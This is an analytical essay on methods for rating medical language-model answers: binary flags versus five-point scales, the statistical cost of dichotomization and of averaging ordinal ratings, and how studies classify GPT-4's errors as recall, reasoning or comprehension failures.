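A simple model shows how much gets lost. Suppose that each sentence of an answer states one fact, and that each fact has the same chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others. For an answer with *n* sentences,

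P(flag for incorrect recall) = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

P(flag for correct recall) = 1 − *e*^*n*

| Chance that a fact is wrong | Correct flag, 5 sentences | Incorrect flag, 5 sentences | Incorrect flag, 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99.9% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 99.9% |

A model that gets half its facts wrong would still receive the flag for correct recall on 97% of its five-sentence answers, about the same rate as the clinicians in the Med-PaLM study. Because of this severe ceiling effect, the flag can reveal a model that recalls almost nothing useful but can't distinguish a mediocre model from an excellent one.

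The negative flag works better for good models, but it depends heavily on answer length. When errors are rare, doubling the length of an answer nearly doubles its chance of being flagged, even if the model is no less accurate per sentence. In the Med-PaLM study, the median answer was about 338 characters for clinicians and 566 for Med-PaLM. If clinicians had written answers as long as Med-PaLM's and made errors at the same rate per character, the share of their answers showing incorrect recall would have risen from 3.6% to about 6%. Med-PaLM's share was 16.9%, so length explains only a small part of the difference.

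Google's researchers ran into the ceiling when they evaluated the next model, Med-PaLM 2. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, reported these positive flags on the same 140 questions:

| Flag | Med-PaLM 2 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct comprehension | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| Correct recall | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Correct reasoning | 97.4% | 97.1% |

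None of these differences is statistically significant. Researchers would need roughly 3,800 answers from each source to reliably distinguish a true rate of 97% from one of 98%.

Med-PaLM 2 seemed to beat the original Med-PaLM on three of the 12 items: correct reasoning, incorrect recall and incorrect reasoning. But a study that makes many comparisons will find some differences by luck. When the journal version, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), applied a stricter threshold to allow for this, no significant differences remained.

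Harder questions can lower the scores enough to separate the models again. The researchers wrote 240 questions meant to draw out harmful or biased answers, on topics such as medical misinformation and unequal access to care. On these, the original Med-PaLM showed correct reasoning in 81.1% of ratings and Med-PaLM 2 in 95.9%. The flags were the same as before, so the earlier failure to separate the models came at least partly from easy questions.

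### Comparing two answers side by side

The other solution was to ask which of two answers was better. Physicians saw two answers to the same question, in random order and without being told where each came from, and chose one or declared a tie on each of nine axes. For comprehension, recall and reasoning, a single choice replaced the separate flags for success and failure, such as which answer "demonstrates better recall of knowledge". The researchers also expanded the set to 1,066 questions. The table gives the percentage of questions on which physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2, preferred the other answer, or saw a tie.

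| Axis | Med-PaLM 2 / physician / tie | Med-PaLM 2 / Med-PaLM / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 56.9 / 9.6 / 33.5 | 43.2 / 18.1 / 38.7 |
| Recall | 80.1 / 8.8 / 11.2 | 57.9 / 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Reasoning | 73.0 / 8.4 / 18.6 | 56.6 / 21.8 / 21.6 |

The comparisons showed large differences that had not appeared in the flags, but they give no absolute level. One answer can be rated better on reasoning even when both are poorly reasoned, so a developer can't tell from the comparisons how often the model makes reasoning errors.

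Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may also have improved Med-PaLM 2's ratings. On the original 140 questions, its median answer was 794 characters, more than twice the physicians' median. A longer answer has room for more facts, which should help most on recall, where Med-PaLM 2 won most often.

### Did the three skills move together?

Raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to physicians' on 57% of questions for comprehension and 80% for recall, mostly because they called more ties on comprehension. When they did choose a side, they favored Med-PaLM 2 at similar rates on all three axes. Against physicians, the rates were 86% for comprehension, 90% for recall and 90% for reasoning. Against the original Med-PaLM, they were 70%, 73% and 72%.

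Feng and colleagues found a similar result with very different raters. Their crowd workers preferred human explanations to the model's by 72% to 24% on medical accuracy and 72% to 25% on informativeness, but slightly preferred the model's on readability.

Such a pattern could come from a halo effect or from a model that really is better at everything. We can't tell which from the overall percentages, because they don't show whether the same answers won on each axis. Given the published totals, Med-PaLM 2 could have beaten physicians on both recall and reasoning for 58% of the questions, if the wins were independent, or for 73%, if it won on recall every time it won on reasoning.

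However, the raters could evidently separate inaccurate or irrelevant content from general quality. When they compared Med-PaLM 2 with physicians, they found more such content in the model's answer for 26.6% of the questions and in the physician's for 14.1%. This was the only one of the nine axes on which the physicians did better. Separating such content from general quality is easier than separating poor recall from poor reasoning.

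The best evidence that separate flags could tell reasoning errors from recall errors comes from the 240 harder questions. Between Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, signs of incorrect reasoning fell from 20.2% of ratings to 3.9%, while signs of incorrect recall fell only from 29.1% to 14.3%. Incorrect recall went from about 1.4 times as common as incorrect reasoning to almost four times as common. A halo effect would tend to lower both rates together. The change in ratio also isn't readily explained by the possibility that wrong facts are easier to spot than bad inferences, since that would apply to both models.

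## What changes when yes-or-no becomes a five-point scale?

Bolton and colleagues designed their rating form in response to Med-PaLM's, which they found "lacking in nuance". They said that a yes-or-no item can't distinguish an answer with one minor recall error from an answer full of errors, and that the form's ratings of comprehension, retrieval and reasoning were "highly correlated", which made it hard to separate one skill from another.

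The complaint about minor errors is clearly right, but the complaint about correlation is harder to assess. Bolton and colleagues give no data for it. They argue only that a model must combine all three skills to answer a question. But one skill can fail while another works, as when a model reasons soundly from a misremembered fact. Med-PaLM's published percentages don't show whether the complaint is right either.

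Yes-or-no items also make correlations look weaker than they are. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give a formula for what happens when someone cuts two normally distributed measures in half at their averages:

correlation after the cuts = (2/π) × arcsin(correlation before)

If physicians' underlying impressions of recall and reasoning correlated at 0.80, two yes-or-no items that split those impressions at the median would correlate at only 0.59. Five-point ratings of the three skills would therefore have been a good way to test the complaint, but Bolton and colleagues dropped the skills instead.

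### Six axes with five levels

With advice from four physicians, they reduced Med-PaLM's 12 items to six axes and described each of the five levels on every axis. The table paraphrases three of those descriptions for each axis.

| Axis | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All major points covered | Some important points, but significant details missing | No correct, relevant information |
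| Error free | No medical errors | Two errors | Four or more errors |
| Appropriate | Question interpreted properly, all necessary assumptions stated | Interpretation somewhat appropriate, assumptions missing | No attempt to answer appropriately |
| Harm extent | No harm | Moderate harm | Death or life-threatening injury |
| Harm likelihood | Very unlikely | Maybe | Certain |
| Bias | None | Moderate | Severe |

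"Error free" is the only axis that raters score by counting errors. Two physicians may disagree about whether a statement is an error, but not about what a score of 3 means. The count doesn't reflect how serious each error is, so an answer with one fatal dosing mistake gets a 4 and an answer with four trivial mistakes gets a 1. The harm axes have to account for severity.

The appropriateness axis helps in rating answers to vague questions. One such question was what medication a 65-year-old man should use for leg pain. A good answer depends on the cause of the pain and the man's other medicines, so it has to include the model's assumptions. An answer that reflected a perfect understanding of the question but left those assumptions out would lose points on this axis.

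### What the physicians found

Three physicians first rated answers to some questions together to agree on standards. Each then worked alone, rating four models' answers to 45 questions. BioGPT-large and BioMedLM were trained only on biomedical papers, while LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B were larger and trained on general text. The physicians saw the answers in random order and didn't know which model had written each one.

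Nearly every answer seems to have received just one rating, since three times 45 is 135 and the test had 140 questions. Bolton and colleagues give no figures for agreement between raters, but they note that a family physician and a heart specialist may tolerate different amounts of risk. A strict physician still should not have favored one model over another, because each physician rated all four answers to a question.

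These were the mean scores:

| Axis | BioGPT-large | BioMedLM | LLaMA 2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.72 | 3.74 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Error free | 3.97 | 4.10 | 4.29 | 4.45 |
| Appropriate | 3.91 | 4.06 | 4.16 | 4.43 |
| Harm extent | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.56 | 4.66 |
| Harm likelihood | 4.70 | 4.61 | 4.69 | 4.79 |
| Bias | 4.94 | 4.96 | 4.92 | 4.97 |

Mistral 7B had the highest mean on every axis. Its lead over LLaMA 2 was statistically significant for completeness (p = 0.021) and appropriateness (p = 0.024), but not for errors (p = 0.22). The paper describes LLaMA 2 as "on par" with Mistral 7B on appropriateness, which doesn't fit the reported p-value.

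Comparing six pairs of models on six axes takes 36 tests, of which about two could come out significant by chance. Only four differences are significant at a threshold that corrects for this (0.05 / 36, or about 0.0014): Mistral 7B beat BioGPT-large on completeness, errors and appropriateness, and BioMedLM on completeness. Its leads over LLaMA 2 are not significant at that threshold. However, the researchers used a test meant for unrelated sets of answers. With a test that compared the models question by question, they might well have found more significant differences.

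The harm and bias axes did not separate any pair of models, even at the ordinary threshold. On bias, every model averaged above 4.9 out of 5, so there was almost no room for a difference.

The four models rank in the same order on completeness, errors and appropriateness, which may again reflect real differences in quality or a halo effect. Bolton and colleagues don't report correlations between the axes, so the new axes may be no easier to tell apart than the ones they replaced.

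### How many errors does a flawed answer contain?

Counting errors did bring a clear gain. The physicians gave 73.1% of Mistral 7B's answers a perfect 5 for "error free", so 26.9% had at least one error. The mean score of 4.45 is 0.55 below perfect, and each point lost stands for one error, so the model made 0.55 errors per answer. Dividing the errors by the share of flawed answers gives

0.55 / 0.269 ≈ 2.0 errors per flawed answer

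This is a minimum, because the scale stops at "four or more" and an answer with seven errors counts as having four.

The table compares Mistral 7B with three invented models.

| | Answers with an error | Errors per flawed answer | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.9% | 2.0 | 4.45 |
| Invented model X | 26.9% | 1 | 4.73 |
| Invented model Y | 55% | 1 | 4.45 |
| Invented model Z | about 14% | 4 | 4.45 |

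A yes-or-no flag would give Mistral 7B and model X the same result, although Mistral 7B makes twice as many errors. The mean score separates those two but gives Mistral 7B, Y and Z the same result. Model Y is often slightly wrong, while Z is rarely wrong but very wrong when it is, so a hospital's preference might depend on whether someone checks the answers. A reader needs both the share of flawed answers and the mean to tell all four models apart, which is a reason to publish how many answers received each score.

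Like a flag, however, the count doesn't adjust for the length of an answer.

### The cost of cutting a scale in two

Statisticians have worked out how much information a researcher loses by turning a graded measure into a binary one. In *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983), the measure and whatever it is compared with are both normally distributed. Cutting the measure in two then multiplies their correlation by

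h / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of cases on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. For a cut in the middle, h is 0.399 and p is 0.5, so the multiplier is 0.798. For a 27/73 split like Mistral 7B's, h is 0.330 and the multiplier is 0.74.

The same multiplier applies to comparisons between two models whose quality differs slightly. Reducing graded ratings to yes-or-no shrinks that difference relative to the random variation in the scores, so detecting the difference takes more answers.

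| Split | Multiplier | Equivalent to discarding |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.80 | 36–38% of answers |
| 27/73 | 0.74 | about 45% |
| 16/84 | 0.66 | about 55% |

In Cohen's example, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 needs 84 cases with the full measure but 133 after a split in the middle. By the same reasoning, a 27/73 split would require about 155.

In simulations by MacCallum and colleagues, cutting graded scores into two categories removed good information along with noise. The team was testing some researchers' argument that the cut is justified because raters can only be trusted to tell good from bad. When 80% of the variation in the original scores reflected real differences, only 50–60% did after a cut in the middle, depending on how the team defined a real difference.

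These results apply to a continuous measure, and a five-point scale is a coarse version of one. But Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, write that the loss of information "can be quite small" with four or five groups. If raters use all five grades equally often, the multiplier is about 0.94 under the same assumptions.

But raters rarely use all the grades equally often. Suppose that 73.1% of answers have no errors, 12% have one, 6.5% have two, 3.5% have three and 4.9% have four. These shares are invented, but they fit Mistral 7B's published totals. The multiplier for the five-point scale is then only about 0.75, compared with 0.74 for a yes-or-no item. Because so many answers get the top grade, dividing the flawed answers into four grades adds almost nothing, at least if one model is slightly better than another throughout the scale. The extra grades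 help when models differ in some other way. For example, Mistral 7B and model X give flawed answers equally often, but those answers are not equally bad.

The assumption of normality is also doubtful. Cohen expected real data to depart from it only mildly, which would make the multipliers 1% to 15% higher, but error counts can depart from it a lot. MacCallum and colleagues reject nearly every reason for cutting a scale in two, but allow a possible exception for counts with a great many cases at the extreme. Their example is cigarettes smoked per day. Most people answer zero, so a split into smokers and nonsmokers makes sense, although it discards the difference between light and heavy smokers. Streiner makes a similar exception for highly skewed measures in the abstract of *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002).

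The "error free" rating looks much like the cigarette count. It is sensible to ask whether an answer has any errors, but researchers should also ask how many errors the flawed answers contain.

All of this also assumes that a yes-or-no verdict is a graded judgement divided at a cutoff. A physician who has only two options may think about the answer differently, and the formula can't account for that.

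### What happened to the type of error?

The new form gives more information about the severity of errors and much less about their type. An answer loses a point for "error free" whether it misstates a dose or states the dose correctly but draws a bad inference from it. Med-PaLM's form had separate, though imperfect, flags for these two errors.

Missing facts, which are also retrieval errors, lower the completeness score, but a model may leave out a fact because it lacked it, misread the question or kept the answer short. Comprehension errors come closest to having their own scale, since a 2 for appropriateness means that the model's interpretation of the question was flawed. But a 3 or a 4 mixes interpretation with unstated assumptions. Physicians also used the form to sort the questions into diagnosis, treatment and so on, which shows where errors occur but not what kind they are. Mistral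 7B made 0.34 errors per answer about diagnosis and 0.61 per answer about treatment, but either figure could consist entirely of wrong facts or entirely of bad inferences.

To compare Mistral 7B with Med-PaLM 2, whose raters had used yes-or-no items, Bolton and colleagues had to convert their graded ratings back to yes-or-no. They no longer had a rating for comprehension, so they suggested that an answer with at least a 3 for both completeness and appropriateness "could be construed" as showing it. By that rule, 97.9% of Mistral 7B's answers showed comprehension, while the figure for Med-PaLM 2 was 97.1%.

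This rule is a poor substitute because it can count a retrieval error as a failure of comprehension. For example, a model that understands a question but knows only one relevant fact gets a 2 for completeness. The rule can also miss a comprehension error, since an answer can get a 3 for appropriateness when its interpretation is only "somewhat appropriate".

The 97.1% figure also appears to be a mistake. That was the physicians' result in Google's study; Med-PaLM 2's was 98.3%. With the right figure, Mistral 7B is slightly behind Med-PaLM 2 instead of slightly ahead. Neither gap is large enough to matter, but the claim that the two models had comparable comprehension depends on this conversion.

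The cut-off also differed between axes. A 3 was good enough for comprehension, while only a 5 counted as free of errors or bias. Altman and Royston warn against trying several cut-offs and keeping the one with the most convincing result. Bolton and colleagues show no sign of having done this, and their choices mostly follow the wording of the two forms. But anyone who converts grades to yes-or-no could do it, and readers can't check how the cut-off affected the result without the full distribution of scores.

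Mistral 7B scored 73.1% on one combined error rating, while Med-PaLM 2 scored above 90% on each of several items that covered different kinds of error. Comparing these results exaggerates Med-PaLM 2's lead, though it was very probably the more accurate model. If raters flagged three kinds of error in 9% of answers each, and never two in the same answer, 27% of the answers would have some error, which is Mistral 7B's rate.

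### Averaging ordered grades

A mean score of 4.21 for completeness treats the step from 5 to 4 as equal to the step from 2 to 1, though nobody knows whether it is. *Likert scales* (Jamieson, 2004) repeats the old objection that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half". A researcher who wants to average scores should be able to say what unit they are in.

The error count passes this test except at the bottom, where "four or more" isn't a definite number. The other axes fail it, and on harm extent the failure could be dangerous. If a model gives four harmless answers and one that could kill the patient, its scores are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, with a mean of 4.2. That is higher than the mean of 4.0 for a model whose five answers could each do mild harm.

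Researchers who average graded ratings usually argue that averages work well enough in practice. Sullivan and Artino (2013), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, cite evidence from real and simulated data that standard tests based on means tend to give the right answer even when the data badly violate their assumptions. They conclude that researchers may use these tests on graded ratings. However, they recommend describing the ratings by showing how many fell into each category, and they see little use in means with two decimal places. Bolton and colleagues cite this article in support of their five-point scale but report means to two decimal places.

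More recently, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) showed in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that tests treating grades as evenly spaced numbers can find differences that don't exist, miss real ones and even reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several ratings did not solve these problems. Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models, which assume that each rater has a continuous impression of quality and chooses a grade according to which thresholds that impression falls between. The software estimates the thresholds from the data, so they need not be evenly spaced.

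The choice of analysis can make a practical difference for ratings of computer-generated text. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted ordered-probit models to existing ratings, then used the results to simulate experiments in which one system was better than another. The ordered-probit analysis detected the difference more often than the analysis that assumed even spacing between ratings, and it did about as well with 50 texts as the other did with 100. The simulated data came from an ordered-probit model, which favored that analysis. But if the result holds for real raters, assuming even spacing can waste as much information as reducing the scale to two points.

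A single summary, such as the mean, is sometimes not enough to compare two groups on a five-point scale. In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) describe an invented survey of how often Marines and college students feel sad, from "never" (1) to "always" (5). The students seem sadder because their mean is 3.62 and the Marines' is 2.75, but 30% of the Marines are always sad, compared with 20% of the students. Schnuerch and colleagues argue that comparing averages is meaningful only if one group is ahead at every possible cut-off.

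Bolton and colleagues partly avoided these problems because their significance tests used only the order of the scores, so their conclusions about which model did better don't depend on equal steps between scores. But a test based on order can still miss a pattern like the Marines', and for a medical model the worst few answers may matter most.

### Newer models near the top of the scale

The four models in that study were small even for 2024. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. They collected answers to 507 clinical scenarios, written by Kenyan nurses, from Kenyan clinicians and five models (GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and o3). Six family physicians, working in pairs, rated the answers on 11 five-point scales without being told their source.

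This form is similar to one Bolton and colleagues could have tried, because three of its axes resemble the three skills. The table shows those axes and four others.

| Axis | Clinicians' mean | Range of the models' means |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and addressing the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Logical structure and coherence | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
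| Avoiding omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Avoiding irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Avoiding demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The five-point scale easily separated the clinicians from the models. On omissions, even the weakest model scored more than one and a half points higher than the clinicians. This gap doesn't show that the clinicians were incompetent, since more than half had under a year of experience and their task differed from the models'. The clinicians wrote advice to a nurse, with a median length of 100 words, while the models were told to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and had median lengths of 377 to 1,015 words.

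The scale showed much smaller differences among the models. The best and worst were within about half a point of each other on every axis in the table. OpenAI's o3 had the highest mean on most axes, but the models' uncertainty ranges mostly overlapped. For each model, the estimated chance of a rating of 4 or 5 was above 90% on most axes, even though Mwaniki and colleagues kept the lower score when two physicians differed by one point.

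Agreement between the physicians was also poor. For the models' answers, weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as partial agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.40 across the axes. The clustering of ratings near the top of the scale is probably part of the reason. If nearly every answer deserves a 4 or a 5, chance agreement is high and the physicians can disagree only about small differences.

Each source's average ratings for understanding, knowledge and logic were close together. The clinicians' were all between 2.76 and 2.99, and o3's were 4.74, 4.73 and 4.73. The physicians rated the clinicians much higher for avoiding irrelevant content than for knowledge, so they were not simply giving each source one overall mark. But the averages show no sign that they could tell the three skills apart. Using five levels therefore did not by itself solve the problem of correlated skills. The logic axis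 may also have been a weak test of reasoning, because it covers structure and coherence, and a well-organized answer can still contain a bad inference.

The models in this study date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score even closer to the top of the scale. On some axes, adding levels can separate answers that now get the same top score. For completeness, a designer could divide "excellent" into two or three grades, provided that physicians can tell them apart. An error count can't be extended this way, because no answer can have fewer than zero errors. Once most answers have none, researchers need harder questions, as Google's did when its yes-or-no flags reached their ceiling.

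## What do experts find when they sort wrong answers by cause?

In *Performance of Large Language Models on Medical Oncology Examination Questions*, Longwell, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) recorded both the severity and the type of GPT-4's errors. They gave the model 147 multiple-choice questions about cancer medicine. Most came from the American and European oncology societies, and the team wrote 20 new ones in case the model had seen the others in training. GPT-4 answered 125 (85%) correctly.

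Two oncologists rated each explanation on a four-level scale: right with no errors, right with minor errors, wrong with minor errors, or wrong with major errors. They called an error major if the explanation showed a limited understanding of the core concepts. Their agreement on this scale was high (weighted kappa 0.83), but that figure does not cover the type of error.

### Twenty-two wrong answers about cancer

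Of the 22 wrong answers, 13 had minor errors and 9 had major ones. The oncologists also recorded which skills had failed:

| Errors in the explanation | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Recall only | 14 |
| Reasoning only | 3 |
| Recall and reasoning | 3 |
| Comprehension only | 1 |
| Comprehension and recall | 1 |

Recall therefore failed in 14 + 3 + 1 = 18 of the 22 answers (82%), reasoning in 3 + 3 = 6 (27%) and comprehension in 2 (9%).

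The dates of the evidence support this ranking without relying on anyone's judgement of error type. GPT-4 got 11% of the questions wrong when the necessary evidence dated from before 2018, 15% when it dated from 2018 or 2019, and 33% when it was more recent. Models see less text about recent findings, so weak recall would produce this pattern. But the most recent group had only 21 questions, and 12 of the 22 wrong answers concerned evidence from before 2018.

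The model may have stored some of the missing facts. When Longwell and colleagues gave GPT-4 a second attempt, it corrected 12 of the 22 wrong answers, compared with about six expected from random guessing among the remaining options. Since 18 of the 22 contained a recall error, at least eight of the corrected answers did too. Luck could explain a few of these, but others resemble the facts that Calderon and colleagues found models had stored but could not produce on demand.

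"Recall error" is also a broad label. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) has separate categories for outdated advice, mixtures of old and new advice, and wrong doses. A developer would probably treat outdated advice differently from a dose that was never right.

### Minor errors that could cause harm

The oncologists rated 18 of the 22 wrong answers as having a medium or high likelihood of causing moderate or severe harm if a doctor acted on them. Thirteen of the 22 had only minor errors, so at least 9 of those 13 (13 + 18 − 22) could plausibly hurt a patient. The ratings can differ because "minor" describes how well the model seemed to understand the subject, and a model that seems to understand a subject well can still recommend the wrong drug.

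In one of the four most dangerous answers, GPT-4 recommended cisplatin, the standard chemotherapy, for a patient with bladder cancer. The drug would be dangerous for this patient, whose kidneys had only partly recovered from an injury.

The two harm scales, however, gave the same information. Experts rated the extent of harm as severe for every answer they rated high on likelihood, and as mild for every answer they rated low. The likeliest harms in this small sample may really have been the worst ones, or there may have been a halo effect, where an expert's rating on one scale influences the other.

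### A colon cancer question with more than one reading

Longwell and colleagues printed one of the wrong answers in full. The question describes a 61-year-old woman whose colon cancer has spread to her liver and lungs. Four months of treatment with fluorouracil, leucovorin, oxaliplatin and bevacizumab have shrunk the tumors, but she has fatigue and nerve damage that stops her from gardening and cooking. Her cancer has a *BRAF* V600E mutation. The options were to continue the treatment, switch to capecitabine and bevacizumab, switch to encorafenib and cetuximab, or replace the oxaliplatin with irinotecan, another chemotherapy drug.

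The oncologists wanted to keep the treatment and drop only the oxaliplatin. The capecitabine option does this because the body converts the drug into fluorouracil. GPT-4 correctly attributed the nerve damage to oxaliplatin and mentioned capecitabine as a possible alternative. But it recommended switching to encorafenib and cetuximab, noting that they had improved survival in patients with the mutation.

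The oncologists called this a reasoning error. The explanation contains most of the information needed to reach the right answer, and a side effect of one drug is no reason to abandon a combination that is working. GPT-4 also never explained why capecitabine would be worse.

However, the same text could show missing knowledge. At the time, the trial evidence for encorafenib and cetuximab came from patients whose cancer had grown despite earlier treatment, a condition GPT-4's explanation leaves out. If the model lacked this fact, the error is one of recall, and its inference was fairly reasonable, since the drugs help patients with this mutation and this patient has it.

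This could even be a comprehension error. The explanation never mentions that the tumors had shrunk, so GPT-4 may have overlooked the most important detail. Calling it a reasoning error is defensible, but missing knowledge explains the wrong answer at least as well.

The harm rating does not depend on this choice. The oncologists gave the answer a medium likelihood and moderate extent of harm because, whichever skill failed, the patient would get worse treatment but would not be in immediate danger. The study's main result does not depend on it either. Reasoning errors would outnumber recall errors only if the oncologists relabelled at least seven recall errors as reasoning errors.

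### Three hundred answers marked passage by passage

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Roy, Khatua and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite result with the same model. They collected GPT-4's answers to 5,072 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, and 919 of the answers (18%) were wrong. The answers averaged more than 250 words because the prompt asked the model to explain its choice and say why the other options were wrong.

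The team took 300 of the wrong answers at random and recruited 44 annotators online. All had a degree in medicine or a related field, and three quarters had worked in a clinical setting. Three annotators read each answer, highlighted the faulty passages and labelled them. An answer could receive several labels from this list:

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Sticking with a wrong diagnosis; incorrect or vague conclusion; ignoring missing information |
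| Knowledge | Unsupported medical claim; non-medical factual error |
| Comprehension | Misunderstanding the task, for example by choosing two options; inventing details that the question did not contain |
| No error | Reasonable response; cannot pick any category |

Sticking with a wrong diagnosis accounted for 26.9% and incorrect or vague conclusions for 22.2%. Together with unsupported medical claims, they made up 61.8%. If all these percentages have the same base, unsupported medical claims accounted for about 13%, and the two reasoning errors combined were almost four times as common.

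Some of the reasoning errors are clear. One question asked for a true statement about a patient with Friedreich's ataxia, an inherited nerve disease, and the correct option said that the mutated gene is on chromosome 9. GPT-4 rejected this option because the gene is at a particular place on chromosome 9, "not just chromosome 9". Its explanation contained the fact needed to choose the correct option, so the error was in the reasoning.

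Roy and colleagues also suggest that an early wrong diagnosis causes other errors, as the model invents or ignores details to support it. When the label for this error appeared alongside others, it came first in 60% of cases and last in 26%. But this error is defined as a wrong answer stated early in the response, so its label would tend to come first even if the error caused no others.

### Wrong answers that experts found reasonable

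The annotators, who knew the official answers, labelled 28.8% of the wrong answers "reasonable response", meaning that they found no false statement or flawed reasoning in them. GPT-4's arguments may have been so convincing that the annotators missed the flaws, which is the explanation Roy and colleagues tend to favour. Some questions may also have had more than one defensible answer, and two annotators disputed official answers.

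A later test fits the idea that many of these questions were close calls. Roy and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same questions again five months later. Of the 191 wrong answers that at least two annotators had given the same label, GPT-4 corrected 47, and 27 of those had been labeled "reasonable". If 28.8% of the 191 answers (about 55) had that label, GPT-4 corrected roughly half of the reasonable answers but only about 15% of the others.

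The same problem appears in *MedUPS* (2026), which tests whether models can predict what happened next in published reports of unusual medical cases. On questions about what to do next, none of the researchers' best tuned model's failures was a clinical error. In about three quarters of them, the model chose one defensible step and the doctors in the report had taken another first. Such answers have no error type, so a form that requires raters to choose one will inflate the count for some category.

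Roy and colleagues' annotators agreed less than the paper suggests. For 109 of the 300 answers, no two of the three annotators chose the same label. The paper describes agreement as quite high, with a median Jaccard similarity of 64%. This measure divides the number of entries two annotators share by the number of different entries they made between them, and here it counted blank categories as well as marked ones. On the most natural reading of the method, two annotators who each marked only one of the nine categories, but not the same one, would still score 64%, because they would share seven blanks out of 11 different entries.

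### Why do the two studies disagree?

Both studies examined GPT-4 in 2023, so the model is an unlikely explanation. The studies differed in other ways:

| | Longwell and colleagues | Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Specialist cancer exams, 28% needing evidence from 2018 or later | General medical licensing questions |
| Raters | Two oncologists on the research team | 44 annotators recruited online |
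| What raters had besides the answer | Official answer, with explanation and references | Official answer |
| Labels for recall | One broad label | False statements only |
| Commonest type | Recall (18 of 22 answers) | Reasoning (about half) |

The questions must account for some of the gap. Specialist treatment changes quickly, and a model trained on a few thousand textbook pages about common diseases may have had very little training data on last year's trial. *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models* found a similar pattern for GPT-5 on a Chinese radiation oncology exam. Of 76 wrong answers the researchers could classify, 43% followed international guidelines where Chinese ones differed, and 21% used data from other countries. In most of these cases, GPT-5 gave factual information, but not the information the exam required.

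In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study of scientists' questions about their own papers, the mix of errors also varied with the type of question. With the same model and error categories, incomplete answers made up 44% of the errors on questions about procedures and 23% on questions that asked for a critical evaluation. Only nine questions were about procedures, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

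The definitions probably matter at least as much. Roy and colleagues illustrate "sticking with a wrong diagnosis" with a question about a boy who has signs of diabetes. The correct option was that his body's total potassium had fallen. GPT-4 focused on a dangerous complication of diabetes and rejected this option on the grounds that total potassium "is usually high" in that condition. This is a plain factual error about the point the question tested. Roy and colleagues use it as their model case of a reasoning error, but Longwell and colleagues' oncologists would presumably have called it a recall error.

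Roy and colleagues' list also has no label for a medical fact that the model left out. Longwell and colleagues' recall label covered missing facts, which may have been most of what it covered. They reported no hallucinations in any answer, and their definition of a hallucination was content that cannot be verified or conflicts with facts. Taken literally, this means the 18 recall errors were omissions. An annotator using Roy and colleagues' list would have had to put such answers under another label, and "incorrect or vague conclusion" would have been a natural choice.

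Both studies allowed several labels per answer, so a single-label rule can't explain the disagreement. But the oncologists recorded only 26 failures in 22 wrong answers, or about 1.2 each, while the expert in Liévin and colleagues' study flagged 2.1 skills per wrong answer. If the oncologists had looked for any sign of failure, they would probably have found more bad reasoning as well as missing facts.

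Differences in the raters' knowledge and time may have widened the gap between the results. A careful reader can notice a vague conclusion without special knowledge, but has to know or look up the facts to see that a medical claim is false. Roy and colleagues' annotators had about five minutes per answer. The oncologists were specialists in the subject and had written many of the reference explanations.

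### What happens when someone reuses the categories?

A small German study offers a partial test of these explanations because it applied Roy and colleagues' categories to specialist questions. In *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models*, Stalp, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gave 23 cases of cervical cancer or suspected precancer to ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Reasoning errors were again the most common. In ChatGPT-5's eight wrong answers, the team found four reasoning errors, two knowledge errors, one comprehension error and three reasonable responses.

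This suggests that the choice of categories matters more than the specialty. The evidence is weak, though, because there were so few errors and because the researchers had uploaded the relevant guidelines, which should have reduced recall errors.

The uploaded guidelines also made the error categories harder to tell apart. If a model makes a claim that the guideline doesn't support, it may have misremembered a medical fact or misread the document. Stalp and colleagues called all such claims knowledge errors, and dropped the seven detailed labels because they could not always tell which one applied. *Med-V1* (2026), which tests whether models can judge if a source supports a medical claim, goes further and defines "misinterpreting the source" as a knowledge error, not a comprehension error.

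The correct answer to one of the cervical cancer cases depended on a trial that had changed practice but was not yet in the guideline. ChatGPT-5 followed its instructions and chose the wrong option based on the guideline, while ChatGPT-4o did not follow them and chose the right option based on the trial. Stalp and colleagues labelled ChatGPT-5's answer reasonable and considered its reasoning better than ChatGPT-4o's.

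### Newer models and newer categories

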